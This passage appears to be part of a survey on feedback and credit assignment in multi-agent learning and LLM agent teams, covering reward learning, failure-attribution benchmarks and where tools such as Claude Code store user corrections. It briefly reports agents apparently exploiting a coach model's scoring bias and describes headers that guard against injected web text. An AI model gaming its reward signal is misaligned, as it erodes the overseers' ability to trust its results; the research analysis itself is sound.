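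In the simplest version of the procedure, the program tries changing one agent at a time, keeps the change if that agent's teacher approves, and stops when no teacher approves of any further change. The paper proves that this ends in a Nash equilibrium, which may still be a poor result. For example, two arms carrying the bag towards the water would keep doing so, because neither can improve the result by changing alone. The practical version of MAGPIE maximises the summed rewards instead, so it could find the joint change if the agents happened to try it.

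Adding up the rewards is also a problem because comparisons may not determine the scale of an agent's reward. If A's learned rewards come out twice as large as they should, the team will favour A's job over everyone else's. The paper's error bound for limited data assumes that all the agents' rewards have the same scale.

The experiments used hand-written rules as teachers. One task simulated a phone factory with three stages, each run by one agent: mounting components, assembly and testing. Each agent chose how fast its stage should run, and faster work used more energy. The rule for judging the first agent counted that agent's throughput and the factory's overall output, and penalised a build-up of unfinished phones at its own stage and the next. Whoever wrote this rule had already decided how the first stage should serve the whole factory.

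With such teachers, MAGPIE did about as well as a standard method that learned from the true reward, both in the factory and in three simpler tasks. This was still true when one of those tasks had six agents instead of three.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* reports that MAGPIE outperformed MAPT and a simpler method that learns one reward for the team. This is weak evidence against team-level feedback, because the team-level methods received a random label whenever the agents' teachers disagreed about a pair of recordings. The random labels were meant to imitate an overloaded human judge. If three teachers' preferences were independent, they would disagree about three quarters of all pairs. Real preferences within a team are probably more alike, but when they conflict, a supervisor who knows what the team is for can often tell that one agent's improvement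 outweighs another's lapse, and would not have to choose at random.

The separate reward models also fix the scope of every judgement in advance. A supervisor's judgement of A never changes B's reward model, even if A and B do the same job. The boats share a single reward model, so a judgement of one boat changes the scores of all of them. A compromise, which neither study tried, would be a reward model with one part that all the agents share and a smaller part for each agent, like the division of a goal weight into s and d_i.

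### Different weights for agents with the same goal

Agents that share a goal may still need different instructions. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents choose positions on a line. The team does best when agent 1 stands at +0.5 and agent 2 at −0.5. Each agent also gets one extra reward for being near +1 and another for being near −1, and its weights determine how much each reward counts. Equal weights draw an agent towards 0, three quarters of the weight on +1 draws it towards +0.5, and three quarters on −1 draws it towards −0.5.

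Each agent maximises the team's return plus its own extra reward. The table shows where the agents settle.

| Weight on +1 (agent 1, agent 2) | Average positions | Team return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | +0.25, −0.25 | −1.5625 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | +0.5, −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 0 | −1.75 |

Random variation in the agents' actions lowers the return by 1.5 in every row, so the second row is the best possible result. If the agents have to share weights, equal weights give the highest return. The right individual weights recover all of the return lost by sharing. Swapping the individual weights between agents is worse than sharing, because each agent's extra reward then pulls it towards the place where its teammate should be.

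In this example the extra rewards hinder the agents, since agents that maximised the team's return alone would also find the best positions. Individual weights matter more in tasks where success is rare and agents need some guidance along the way. In one such task, two agents had to occupy two different landmarks. They succeeded every time with learned weights, and 80% of the time with the best comparison method, which gave every agent equal weights. Learned weights showed no clear benefit at a simulated road junction, where a version of the method got 69.6% of cars through, compared with 68.6% for the standard alternative. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

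*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar process in teams that balance finishing a task against saving energy. The team's weights on these goals stay fixed during an episode. The agents' own weights start close to the team's and drift apart during training, as each agent comes to emphasise something different.

In the two-landmark task, the program learned the weights from a known team reward, not from a person's feedback. The example on the line is still relevant to how a team should interpret a supervisor's corrections. A supervisor who pushes agent 1 to the right and agent 2 to the left may have one goal for both. If the team applied each push to both agents, the pushes would cancel out. And if it attributed a push to the wrong agent, it could do worse than if it had treated all agents alike.

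### Turning comments into rewards

Words can name the agents they concern, which marks and comparisons cannot always do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *M³HF*, the system that divides a person's remarks among simulated chefs. The three chefs have to chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad. Training alternates between practice and comments:

1. The chefs practise for 5,000 episodes.
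2. A person watches a recording and comments on it in ordinary language.
3. The language model, a version of GPT-4o from 2024, splits the comment into instructions for particular chefs and instructions for all of them.
4. For each chef, the model chooses a reward template and fills in the details. A template might reward a chef for approaching an object, for performing a certain action, or for getting an ingredient into a certain state.
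5. The program adds the new reward to those the chef already has, and the next round of practice begins.

The program also adjusts how much each reward counts. It gradually reduces the weight of older rewards. After each round, it raises the newest reward's weight if the team did better on the original task than before, and lowers it if not.

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered in a kitchen with a barrier down the middle, where chefs on opposite sides have to pass things to one another.

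| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments turned directly into rewards, without parsing | 45.3 |
| Parsing by the language model, without reweighting | 68.7 |
| Parsing and reweighting | 102.7 |
| Parsing and reweighting, with a comment only at the start | 43.1 |

Parsing raised the return by about half, and reweighting raised it by about half again. The last row shows that the results depend a lot on whether the person sees the mistakes the chefs make as they improve.

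The paper does not report how often the language model assigned an instruction to the right chef. The gain from parsing does not measure this accuracy, because the version without parsing lacked both the structured templates and the division of instructions among chefs. A more direct test would keep the templates but send every instruction to all three chefs. Any drop in returns would measure how much the division had helped.

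The check seems worth making because the paper numbers its agents inconsistently. In its worked example, the red chef is agent 1. In the published prompt, agent 1 is the green chef and the chef in rose is agent 2, while the sample answer starts counting from agent 0. This does not show that instructions went to the wrong agent in the experiments, and current language models would probably split comments more reliably than the 2024 model used there. But a numbering error would be easy to miss, since the chefs could still improve if some of the rewards were useful to whoever received them.

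Reweighting would catch some errors of this kind, but it cannot evaluate each chef's reward separately because the chefs share the reward for the original task. If one comment produces a helpful reward for the red chef and a harmful one for the blue chef, both rewards gain weight when the team improves and lose weight when it does not.

The check also requires the true task reward, so it works against a supervisor who wants something this reward leaves out. If a person asked the chefs to keep a walkway clear and this slowed their salad-making, the program would treat the request as bad advice and give it less weight.

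Wang and colleagues tested unhelpful comments. A simulated observer told the chefs that they had completed the task and had nothing to improve, when they were coordinating badly. The team ended up only slightly worse than one that had received no comments. This suggests that empty praise does little harm, but it doesn't show what happens when an instruction goes to the wrong chef, because the comment contained no instruction.

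For comparison, Wang and colleagues also tested rewards that were fixed in advance and treated every chef alike, such as one for any chef that picked up or chopped an ingredient. These rewards helped to varying degrees, but they sometimes led several chefs to crowd around the same object. Giving an instruction to one chef avoids this, as long as the instruction reaches the right chef.

### The work each method asks of one supervisor

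The methods differ greatly in how practical they would be for one supervisor, because a person cannot label recordings all day as a program can.

| Method | What the supervisor does | Amount | Uses a known task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team-level comparison, as in Bui and colleagues | Picks the better of two team recordings | One answer per pair, whatever the team's size | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Marks every boat in every episode | 50,000 marks per criterion | Yes |
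| *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* | Compares two recordings for one agent at a time | 900 answers per session with three agents, over repeated sessions | No |
| Alkoby and colleagues | Judges each move for effectiveness and acceptability | Two judgements per move for ten games | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Watches a recording and comments | At most five times | Yes |

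An episode with the boats can last 300 seconds, so watching 10,000 of them at normal speed could take more than 800 hours for each criterion. MAGPIE's recordings are only 3 to 20 steps long. At ten seconds per answer, one session with three agents would take two and a half hours, and each extra agent would add 50 minutes. MAGPIE spreads this work among several teachers, which makes each judgement simpler. A single supervisor would have to do all of it, switching from one agent's role to the next.

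Five comments take far less work to give, but the chefs also have less to learn from them. Their original reward already defines success, and the comments only help them achieve it sooner. MAGPIE has to learn the whole goal from the teachers' answers. The boats are in between because they keep their original reward and learn one additional rule at a time.

Team-level comparison keeps the number of answers down, but each answer gets harder as the team grows because the supervisor has to weigh one agent's good work against another's mistakes. The program also has to infer each agent's credit from differences between recordings, which may take many more pairs. None of these experiments compared team-level and agent-level feedback using equal amounts of supervisor time, so they do not show which would teach a team more in an hour.

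A supervisor could also combine the two methods by choosing the better recording and then naming the agent that made the difference. For a team of five, the supervisor would give two answers per pair of recordings instead of five. Naming the agent would be most useful for faults such as crossing paths, where team-level labels did badly. The supervisor could skip that step for faults such as leaving the circle, where team-level labels were enough.

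## Language-model teams: automatic judges and failure records

In a team of language-model agents, another language model may be able to identify which agent caused a result, which would save the supervisor time. The agents work mostly in text, so their messages, programs and error reports can show what each one knew and did. Researchers use these records to give agents credit during training and to find the agent behind a failure. In most of this work, someone has already defined success, for example as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. The evidence is therefore about which agent caused a result, and seldom about what a supervisor meant.

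### A language model that scores every action

*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) describes MAPPA, a method in which a language model called the coach scores every action from 0 to 10. To score an action, the coach reads the agent's role, input and output, and any messages from its tools, such as error reports. Each agent has its own network, which learns from the scores for that agent's actions.

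One of their teams makes predictions from tables of data. A data engineer cleans and saves the data, a modeller trains a prediction model on it, and an analyst applies the model to the cleaned test data. If the data engineer doesn't save the test data, the analyst's program crashes when it cannot find the file. The coach also sees which files the earlier agents saved, so it can trace the crash to the data engineer and give that agent the low score. A rule that blamed whichever agent crashed would give the low score to the analyst instead.

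The coach's instructions help it assign blame by listing the files each agent must save and stating whose fault it is when one is missing. But their scoring guide conflicts with this aim, because it gives 2 or 3 points to code that crashed because of an earlier agent's failure and 4 or 5 to code with errors of its own. A coach that followed the guide literally would score the blameless analyst below one that had made its own mistake. None of the four evaluations printed in the paper involves a missing file, so they do not show how the coach resolved the conflict.

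In the printed evaluations, the coach does find a less obvious fault. A data engineer agent listed the columns to process before creating two new ones, so its program would drop the new columns without crashing. No one could tell from a score for the final predictions which agent had weakened them.

Li, Ren and Yan also trained teams to solve problems from two American mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC. One agent drafts a solution, another checks it by running code, and a third gives the final answer.

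| Team | Test | Before training | Best result during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, larger model | 30 AIME problems | 49.2% | 66.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 32 AMC problems | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| Mathematics, smaller model | 30 AIME problems | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| Mathematics, smaller model | 32 AMC problems | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| Data analysis | 6 tasks, 24 attempts | 50.0% | 66.7% |

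These figures are probably optimistic, because each comes from a single training run, measured when the team did best on the test. The data team's improvement is four more successes in 24 attempts. The baseline is also the untrained team rather than one trained on a shared reward, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from judging the agents separately.

The coach may also have distorted what the data team learned. The team predicted categories in some tasks and numbers in others. After the team's best point, further training reduced its successes on category tasks from nine in 16 attempts to seven, its starting level, while its successes on number tasks stayed at seven in eight. The coach had scored every agent higher on number tasks, by an average of 0.5 to 1.8 points, and Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference. The higher scores may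 have been partly deserved, because the team was better at number tasks from the start. A human supervisor who watched the team for a week might notice that the scores were pulling it towards one kind of work, but the coach cannot detect this because it scores each action in isolation.

### Credit for influencing later agents

MAPPA depends on a language model's opinion of each action. *COSAC* instead calculates credit from the team's rewards. It applies to teams whose agents act in a fixed order, see what earlier agents did, and share one reward. The method has five steps:

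1. The team completes a batch of runs, each of which earns one reward.
2. The program fits a formula that estimates the reward as a sum of numbers, one for each agent's action.
3. To judge an agent's action, the program keeps the earlier agents' actions as they were and samples how the later agents would respond. It does the same for other actions the agent might have taken.
4. The agent's credit is the average estimated reward after its actual action, minus the average over everything it might have done.
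5. The program updates the agents in order, from first to last.

Only the first step requires real rewards. In the third, the later agents choose their actions again, but the formula estimates the results.

An agent's credit has two parts. The direct effect is what its own action adds to the reward, compared with what its actions usually add. The downstream effect is the change it causes in what later agents contribute.

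In an invented example, a planner writes a detailed plan half the time and a brief one otherwise, and a coder writes a program from the plan. The fitted formula gives 1 point for a detailed plan, 2 for a brief one (which takes less time), 6 for a correct program and 0 for a faulty one. The coder succeeds 90% of the time after a detailed plan and 40% of the time after a brief one, so its expected contribution is 5.4 or 2.4 points respectively, and 3.9 on average.

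| Planner's choice | Direct effect | Downstream effect | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 5.4 − 3.9 = +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Brief plan | 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 | 2.4 − 3.9 = −1.5 | −1.0 |

If the planner were trained on the direct effect alone, it would learn to be brief. The coder acts last, so it has no downstream effect, and its credit is its result minus what it usually achieves after the same plan. For a correct program, the coder gets 6 − 5.4 = +0.6 after a detailed plan, but 6 − 2.4 = +3.6 after a brief one.

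If a brief plan leads to a faulty program, the coder's credit is 0 − 2.4 = −2.4 and the planner's is −1.0. A supervisor who sees only the program will probably correct the coder, although the planner should change too.

Like the sum that Bui and colleagues used, this one cannot represent a reward that depends on how actions combine. *COSAC* tests such a case, in which two agents earn a reward only for certain combinations of choices. It measures regret, the average amount by which the team falls short of the best possible reward during training. With separate numbers, regret was 0.144, worse than the 0.104 of agents that learned from the shared reward. Adding a number for every pair of actions reduced regret to 0.084, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the team.

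The next table gives regret in the main tests. Agents chose among four actions in the first two tests, and four small language models worked in turn in the others.

| Test | Shared reward | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple choices, 2 agents | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| Simple choices, 10 agents | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| Science questions, rewarded for agreeing on the right answer | 0.337 | 0.279 |
| Programming, rewarded for passing tests | 0.133 | 0.052 |

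Separate credit helped the team of ten agents but not the pair. The programming result is the least secure, although it looks the most impressive. One of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain, and the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051). Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the gain was mostly in speed. The programming agents also wrote free text, so the program had to group similar messages before it could treat them as actions.

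### What a record must contain

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) test alternative messages directly instead of using the fitted formula. Their method, C3, returns to the point just before one message, replaces it with another that the agent might have written, and lets every later agent continue until the team earns a real reward. It repeats this several times for each alternative. Moghaddasi's simulated fires could be replayed in a similar way, but most physical tasks cannot.

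The credit is correct on average only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, any memory and the choice of which agent acts. If part of the process is random, the program can sample it again, though this adds noise. If an agent has emailed a customer, however, restoring the team's text does not unsend the email. A rerun then starts from a different situation, and the credit is no longer guaranteed to be correct on average.

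In a two-agent team that solved mathematics problems, C3 ranked alternative messages using four reruns of each. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 fresh reruns, only slightly below the 0.73 correlation between two independent sets of 16. A neural network trained to predict the value of each message reached a correlation of 0.29.

Credit was harder to assign in longer chains. When Chen, Sun and colleagues split the reruns of the first agent's messages in half, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.64 in the two-agent team but at 0.01 in a chain of ten. The main reason was that the first agent's choice of message made almost no difference to the result in the longer chain, so there was little credit to assign. Noise also increased, but by much less than the differences between messages shrank.

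They also identify a problem with measuring an agent's credit by deleting its message, as some methods for language-model teams do. A coder that has always received a plan may perform badly without one. The planner then looks valuable even if its plan was poor, because the plan is compared with a situation that doesn't normally occur. This error shifts the credit for all the planner's possible messages by the same amount, so it does not change which plan looks best. But the shift can differ between agents, so it can change which agent appears to be at fault.

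*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies teams that need no reruns. Several agents each propose an answer, a program called a router chooses one, and only the chosen answer earns a reward. In the paper's example, the router chooses agent 1 with probability 0.8 and agent 2 otherwise. Agent 1's contribution is the team's average reward minus what the team would earn with agent 2 alone.

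| Correct answers | Agent 1's average pay if only the chosen agent is paid | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Agent 2 only | 0 | −0.8 |

When both agents are right and the team chooses agent 1's answer, rewarding agent 1 only rewards it for being chosen, because the team would do just as well without it. When only agent 2 is right, choosing agent 1's answer harms the team by displacing the better one, but agent 1's reward of zero does not reflect that harm.

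Ben-Gal and Tong also prove that when agents interact, no fixed number for each agent can account for the value of every possible group. Suppose two robots can each wipe up the same spill. Either robot is worth a clean floor when it works alone, but adds nothing when the other is already there. An agent's contribution therefore depends on which teammates are present, and whose fault something was may depend on that too.

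To estimate contributions, the program needs every agent's answer, the probability that the router would choose it, and the reward of the one chosen. It gives extra weight to rewards from agents that the router seldom chooses, because those rewards are rare. The extra weight can make the estimate very noisy. Once training had made the router confident, the squared size of the learning updates was 15 times as large as under a shared reward. A version without the extra weighting was less noisy than the shared reward but did not improve training in teams of three. In teams of nine, with a router that chose at random, agents that learned from estimated contributions beat those that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

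A supervisor who checks only some of the agents' work leaves a similar record, but cannot say exactly how likely they were to check each agent, whereas a router's probabilities can be recorded exactly.

| Method | What it must observe | What it must run again |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPA | Each agent's role, input, output and tool messages | Nothing |
| COSAC | Each agent's action and the reward of each run | The later agents' choices, but not the scoring of the result |
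| C3 | Everything that affects the later agents | All the later agents, through to a new reward |
| Ben-Gal and Tong | Every proposed answer, the router's probabilities and the reward of the chosen answer | Nothing |

Rerunning gives the most direct evidence, but its benefit depends on the resources it uses. In the two-agent mathematics team, training with C3 produced 82.8% correct answers on one test, compared with 74.5% for a shared reward with the same number of attempts per problem. In the simple-choice tests of *COSAC*, C3 did worse than a shared reward at every team size because it used many of its limited rewards on alternatives, leaving fewer for learning. The tasks differed too much to show when rerunning is worthwhile.

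Only MAPPA can work without a known score, because its coach can judge whether an action was sensible for the agent's role. In that case, the coach's idea of what is sensible replaces the supervisor's.

### Which agent caused a failure, and when

Credit methods compare many runs to train a team. A developer whose team has just failed usually has one record and wants to know what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failures by 127 teams trying to answer questions by searching the web, reading files and running code.

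The task is to find the decisive error, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, provided the later steps were adjusted properly. This definition is counterfactual, but the labels are based on experts' reading of the records.

Three experts divided the records among themselves. For each failure, they noted which agent caused it, at which step and why, and whether they had any doubt. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they discussed until they all agreed. They then checked one another's work. The process took about 84 hours.

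Zhang, Yin and colleagues then asked language models to find the same errors. GPT-4o was best at identifying the agent that made the error when it saw the whole record at once, with 53.5% accuracy. Showing it one step at a time worked best for finding the step where the error occurred, but accuracy was only 14.2%. In records with more than about 90 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero.

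Naming the agent is easier partly because a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. A team that acted on such an answer might change the wrong habit in that agent.

Later work gave the judges more information. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When are impossible to attribute reliably, because the records show what agents wrote but not what they read. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete inputs, outputs and tool messages, and lets a judge rerun the system.

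| What the judge could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

An agent's inputs matter most for finding the step where an error began. An agent that wrote something false may have made it up or copied it from a teammate, and its output looks the same in both cases.

The task is still hard for newer models. In tests reported in *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B examined records from Who&When and TraceElephant one step at a time and found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of records. These tests did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

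According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the agents in Who&When all ran on GPT-4o, and teams of current models may fail in different ways.

### When experts disagree about blame

Low accuracy is harder to interpret because not every failure has one correct answer. In TraceElephant, experts labelled the failures independently. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The experts then settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

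*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the disagreements between annotators. Three experienced AI engineers independently reviewed 289 records and marked every step they thought had contributed to failure. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures are not directly comparable with the other benchmark's, because that benchmark asked for a single decisive step and this one allowed any number.

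Some of this disagreement came from different ideas of how the team should have worked. In one example, an expert thought the agents made a mistake by writing code before searching the web, while another thought this was acceptable. Both experts had the same record, so more information about what happened would not have settled the matter.

In and colleagues argue that language models had seemed poor at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. They had each model examine a record three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared this ranking with the experts' on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On long records from a carefully designed team, the best model scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guesses. On shorter records from automatically designed teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random guesses. Combining several different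 models worked better than asking one model repeatedly. The models clearly recognise many of the steps that experts blame, but 0.44 is far enough from a perfect match that the benchmarks cannot fully explain the earlier poor results.

Even when the events are not in dispute, different rules can hold different agents responsible. Suppose a researcher agent invents a date and a checker agent approves it. Under the rule in Who&When, the researcher is responsible, because its error came first and correcting it would have saved the task. Under the rule in TraceElephant, the checker is responsible if its role was to catch such errors, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes the step where a run first went off course from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

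A supervisor might follow either rule. A supervisor who corrects the checker may think the researcher did nothing unusual, or may be relying on the checker to deal with invented facts from any source. A team that assumes the wrong rule will misread the corrections, even if the supervisor is consistent.

Researchers can also obtain labels by causing failures deliberately. *Aegis* (2025) describes a benchmark that starts from successful runs and inserts errors into particular agents' inputs or outputs, so its makers know where each failure began. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro uses the same approach on a larger scale, with 12,326 failures. Knowing which error they added does not tell the experimenters who should have caught it. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer.

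These benchmarks also start from completed failures, but a supervisor often steps in before the team has failed. The correction may then be based only on the supervisor's prediction that the team would fail.

### From the cause of a failure to the scope of a remark

Suppose a judge identifies the right agent, step and cause. The team still has to decide what to do with the supervisor's remark. In the data team, the data engineer forgot to save the test data and the analyst's program crashed. The supervisor might respond in several ways:

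| The supervisor's remark | Corrected agent | Agents that should probably change |
|---|---|---|
| "Save the test data too." | Data engineer | Data engineer |
| "Save everything the next agent needs." | Data engineer | Data engineer and modeller |
| "Check that your files exist before you start." | Analyst | Every agent that reads files |

The failure and its cause are the same in every row. In the last row, the corrected agent was not at fault, but the advice is sound and applies more widely than you would expect from the diagnosis.

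The labels in these benchmarks do not contain this information. For each failure, Who&When records the responsible agent, the step and the reason. In and colleagues also asked their experts to write what the agent should have done instead, which is close to a correction. But each answer concerns one step, and the experts did not have to say whether other agents should do the same.

An experiment on scope could begin with such records. People would watch a team fail, then correct one agent in their own words. Next, several versions of the team would attempt new tasks, with only the corrected agent changed in one version, every agent changed in another, and some of the others changed as well in the rest. People would choose the version they had wanted, and researchers could use these choices as labels for scope and compare them with a language model's guesses. The experiment would also show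 how often people corrected the agent that caused the failure.

Failure records can still offer some evidence about which agents a correction applies to. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that even judges that were often wrong about individual failures correctly identified which agent in one team made the most decisive errors overall. If a judge found that the modeller had also failed to save files in its past work, that would be a reason to apply a remark about saving files to the modeller as well.

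A pattern of past failures shows which changes would help the team succeed, but a supervisor may have other reasons for a remark. Suppose a research agent takes a wrong date from a website, and the supervisor tells it to stop using that site. The supervisor may think the site is unreliable, so every agent should avoid it. Or the supervisor may want this agent to work from original documents, while a teammate that studies public opinion should keep reading the site. The agent, the step and the wrong date are the same in both cases, so they don't show which reason the supervisor had.

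## Deployed agent tools: where a user's correction is stored

Existing products that run several language-model agents for one user store the user's corrections as text. These corrections do not retrain a model, whereas a takeover does when robots share one policy. An agent can follow a correction only if the text is in its context window, the material the model reads before it acts. Where the correction is written therefore largely determines its scope.

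Suppose a main agent talks to the user and assigns work to a testing agent and a coding agent. The program they work on has a public interface, the functions that other people's programs call. The testing agent renames one of these functions to make it easier to test, and the user tells it, "Do not change the public interface." The correction probably applies to the coding agent too, since it could also break other people's programs by changing those functions.

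### An early design from BMW

In one early design, the timing of a correction determined which agent received it. *BMW Agents* (Crawford, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework in which a planner divides a request into tasks, agents carry them out, and a verifier checks the final result. Each agent repeatedly thinks, acts and reads an observation, usually the result of its last action. An agent can ask a person for help. If a person steps in without being asked, the program gives the remark to whichever agent is running, as an observation.

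If the user comments on the renamed function just after the testing agent has handed over to the coding agent, only the coding agent gets the comment. Each agent has its own short-term memory, which the program deletes when the task ends. A longer-term memory keeps the task's description, result and dependencies, so a later agent could find the finished work there without the comment that shaped it.

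The verifier would not catch a repeat of the mistake either, because it compares the result with the user's original instruction, which came before the correction. Crawford and colleagues explain how to deliver unsolicited feedback but report no measurements of how well it works.

### Talking to one agent in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding assistant. Its main agent can start subagents, each of which does a task in its own context window and returns a report. The documentation is undated, but the page on subagents mentions software versions up to 2.1.319.

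According to Anthropic, a user can open a subagent's transcript and send that subagent a message. If the user corrects the testing agent this way, the coding agent does not receive the correction. The main agent receives the testing agent's report but not the conversation behind it, so the correction reaches the main agent only if it is in the report.

Even then, Claude Code puts a header on the report stating that any instructions inside are the subagent's words and do not carry the user's authority. This is sensible because the subagent may have read a web page containing text designed to hijack the main agent. But it also makes a genuine correction look like one the subagent invented.

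Passing a correction from the main agent to a subagent works better than the reverse. Subagents treat messages from the agent that launched them as normal direction, including mid-task changes. If the user asks the main agent to pass on the remark, both the main agent and the testing agent will know about it.

The user can also name the testing agent with an @ sign in the main conversation. The full message then goes to the main agent, which writes the testing agent's instructions. Whether the main agent sees a message addressed to the testing agent therefore depends on where the user types it.

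Claude Code handles permissions differently from remarks. When a subagent asks for permission, the user can grant it for the rest of the session, and the approval then applies to every agent, including the main one. Pressing Escape refuses only the one action. A user who thinks of both as answers to that subagent may be surprised that the approval applies much more widely than the refusal.

### Keeping a correction in Claude Code

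The remark stays in the testing agent's conversation, and the main agent can resume that agent later. But a new testing agent starts without the remark. To make the correction last, someone has to write it where later agents will read it.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, which mentions versions up to 2.1.239, describes two places where a user's correction can be stored. The first is CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that the user writes or asks Claude to write. The second is auto memory, where Claude keeps its own notes, including a category for corrections. Claude saves what it judges will be useful later, and the user can also ask it to remember something.

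A subagent can have its own memory if the user turns this on. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an older version of the subagents page, shows that Claude Code stores this memory in a folder named after the agent. Later testing agents can therefore read what an earlier one learned. The user can limit the memory to one project or let it cover all of them, and can share a project's memory with colleagues.

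The table follows the correction to each place.

| Where the correction goes | Who knows during the current work | Who knows in a later session | Who decides to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agent's conversation | Testing agent | The same agent, if the user resumes the old session | No one has to |
| Testing agent's own memory | Testing agent | New testing agents | Testing agent, or the user by asking |
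| Main agent's auto memory | Main agent and any agent it tells | Main agent | Main agent, or the user by asking |
| CLAUDE.md | Most agents that start afterwards | Most agents | User |
| A rule attached to the interface's files | Agents that work with those files | Agents that work with those files | User |

Small differences in the user's wording can change where Claude stores the correction. If the user tells the main agent to "remember" the rule, Claude saves it to auto memory, which ordinary subagents do not read. If the user says "add this to CLAUDE.md", Claude saves it to that file, which most subagents read when they start. The exceptions are three built-in agents, which search code, make plans and fetch web pages, and any agent that the user has told to skip the file.

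The last row selects agents by what they are working on. If the user attaches the rule to the files that define the interface, it loads when an agent works with them, even if that agent skips the main CLAUDE.md. This suits the example well because the danger comes from editing those files, whichever agent does it. Büchi and colleagues similarly argued that when simulated agents change roles, a correction should follow the behaviour.

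Anthropic recommends adding a rule to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time or when the user has to repeat a correction from an earlier session. Repetition is good evidence that a rule should last, but weaker evidence that it applies to every agent, since the same testing agent may have made the mistake both times.

### When the main agent chooses the scope

An ordinary subagent starts without the main conversation or its auto memory. The main agent writes a message that explains the task and can include the user's correction. For example, if the user has told the main agent to protect the public interface, the main agent should repeat that rule to a subagent that writes code, but can leave it out for one that checks spelling in the manual.

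This is the closest Claude Code's documented design comes to estimating a correction's scope case by case. However, Anthropic does not leave everything to the main agent's judgement. If a subagent that skips CLAUDE.md needs a rule, Anthropic advises users to restate it when they ask for the work. A subagent called a fork is an exception to the fresh start. It inherits the whole conversation so far, so it would know about a correction the user had already given the main agent.

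Claude Code doesn't give subagents its tool for asking the user questions, so if the testing agent is unsure about the scope of a correction, it cannot use that tool to ask whether the coding agent should follow the rule too. The main agent would usually have to apply the earlier rule for when to ask, but it may not know that there was a correction.

Storing a correction too widely can also cause trouble. Suppose the user also has a redesign agent whose own instructions are to create a new public interface. If CLAUDE.md forbids any change to the interface, the agent has two conflicting instructions. Anthropic warns that when written rules conflict, Claude may follow either one. Telling the redesign agent to skip CLAUDE.md would remove the conflict, but the agent would also lose most of the other rules in the file. It would be simpler to write, "Only the redesign agent may change the public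 interface."

Agents also don't always follow a rule they have read. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md and auto memory as context that Claude tries to follow, with no guarantee that it will, and notes that Claude follows long files less reliably. To block an action regardless of what an agent decides, the user can set up a hook, a program that runs automatically at certain moments. A hook in the session's settings also covers the subagents' actions, so it could stop any of them from editing the file that defines the interface. This would be more reliable than a remark, but it would also block harmless edits to the same file.

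### Teams whose members talk to one another

Claude Code also has an experimental feature, agent teams, which is off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, which mentions versions up to 2.1.296, describes a lead agent and several teammates, each a separate session. The user can speak to any of them. Teammates read CLAUDE.md when they start but do not receive the lead's conversation.

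If the user corrects the testing teammate, the other teammates don't learn of the correction unless that teammate tells them. It can message them by name, but it has to send each one a separate message. Recipients also learn that the message came from another Claude session, not from the user. As with subagents' reports, the correction can therefore reach other agents without the user's authority.

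The remark may also disappear when the user closes the program. By default, teammates run inside the lead's terminal, and resuming the session does not restore them. A replacement testing teammate would know the rule only if the lead included it in the new instructions or someone had written it in a file the teammate reads.

### Codex and files that several products share

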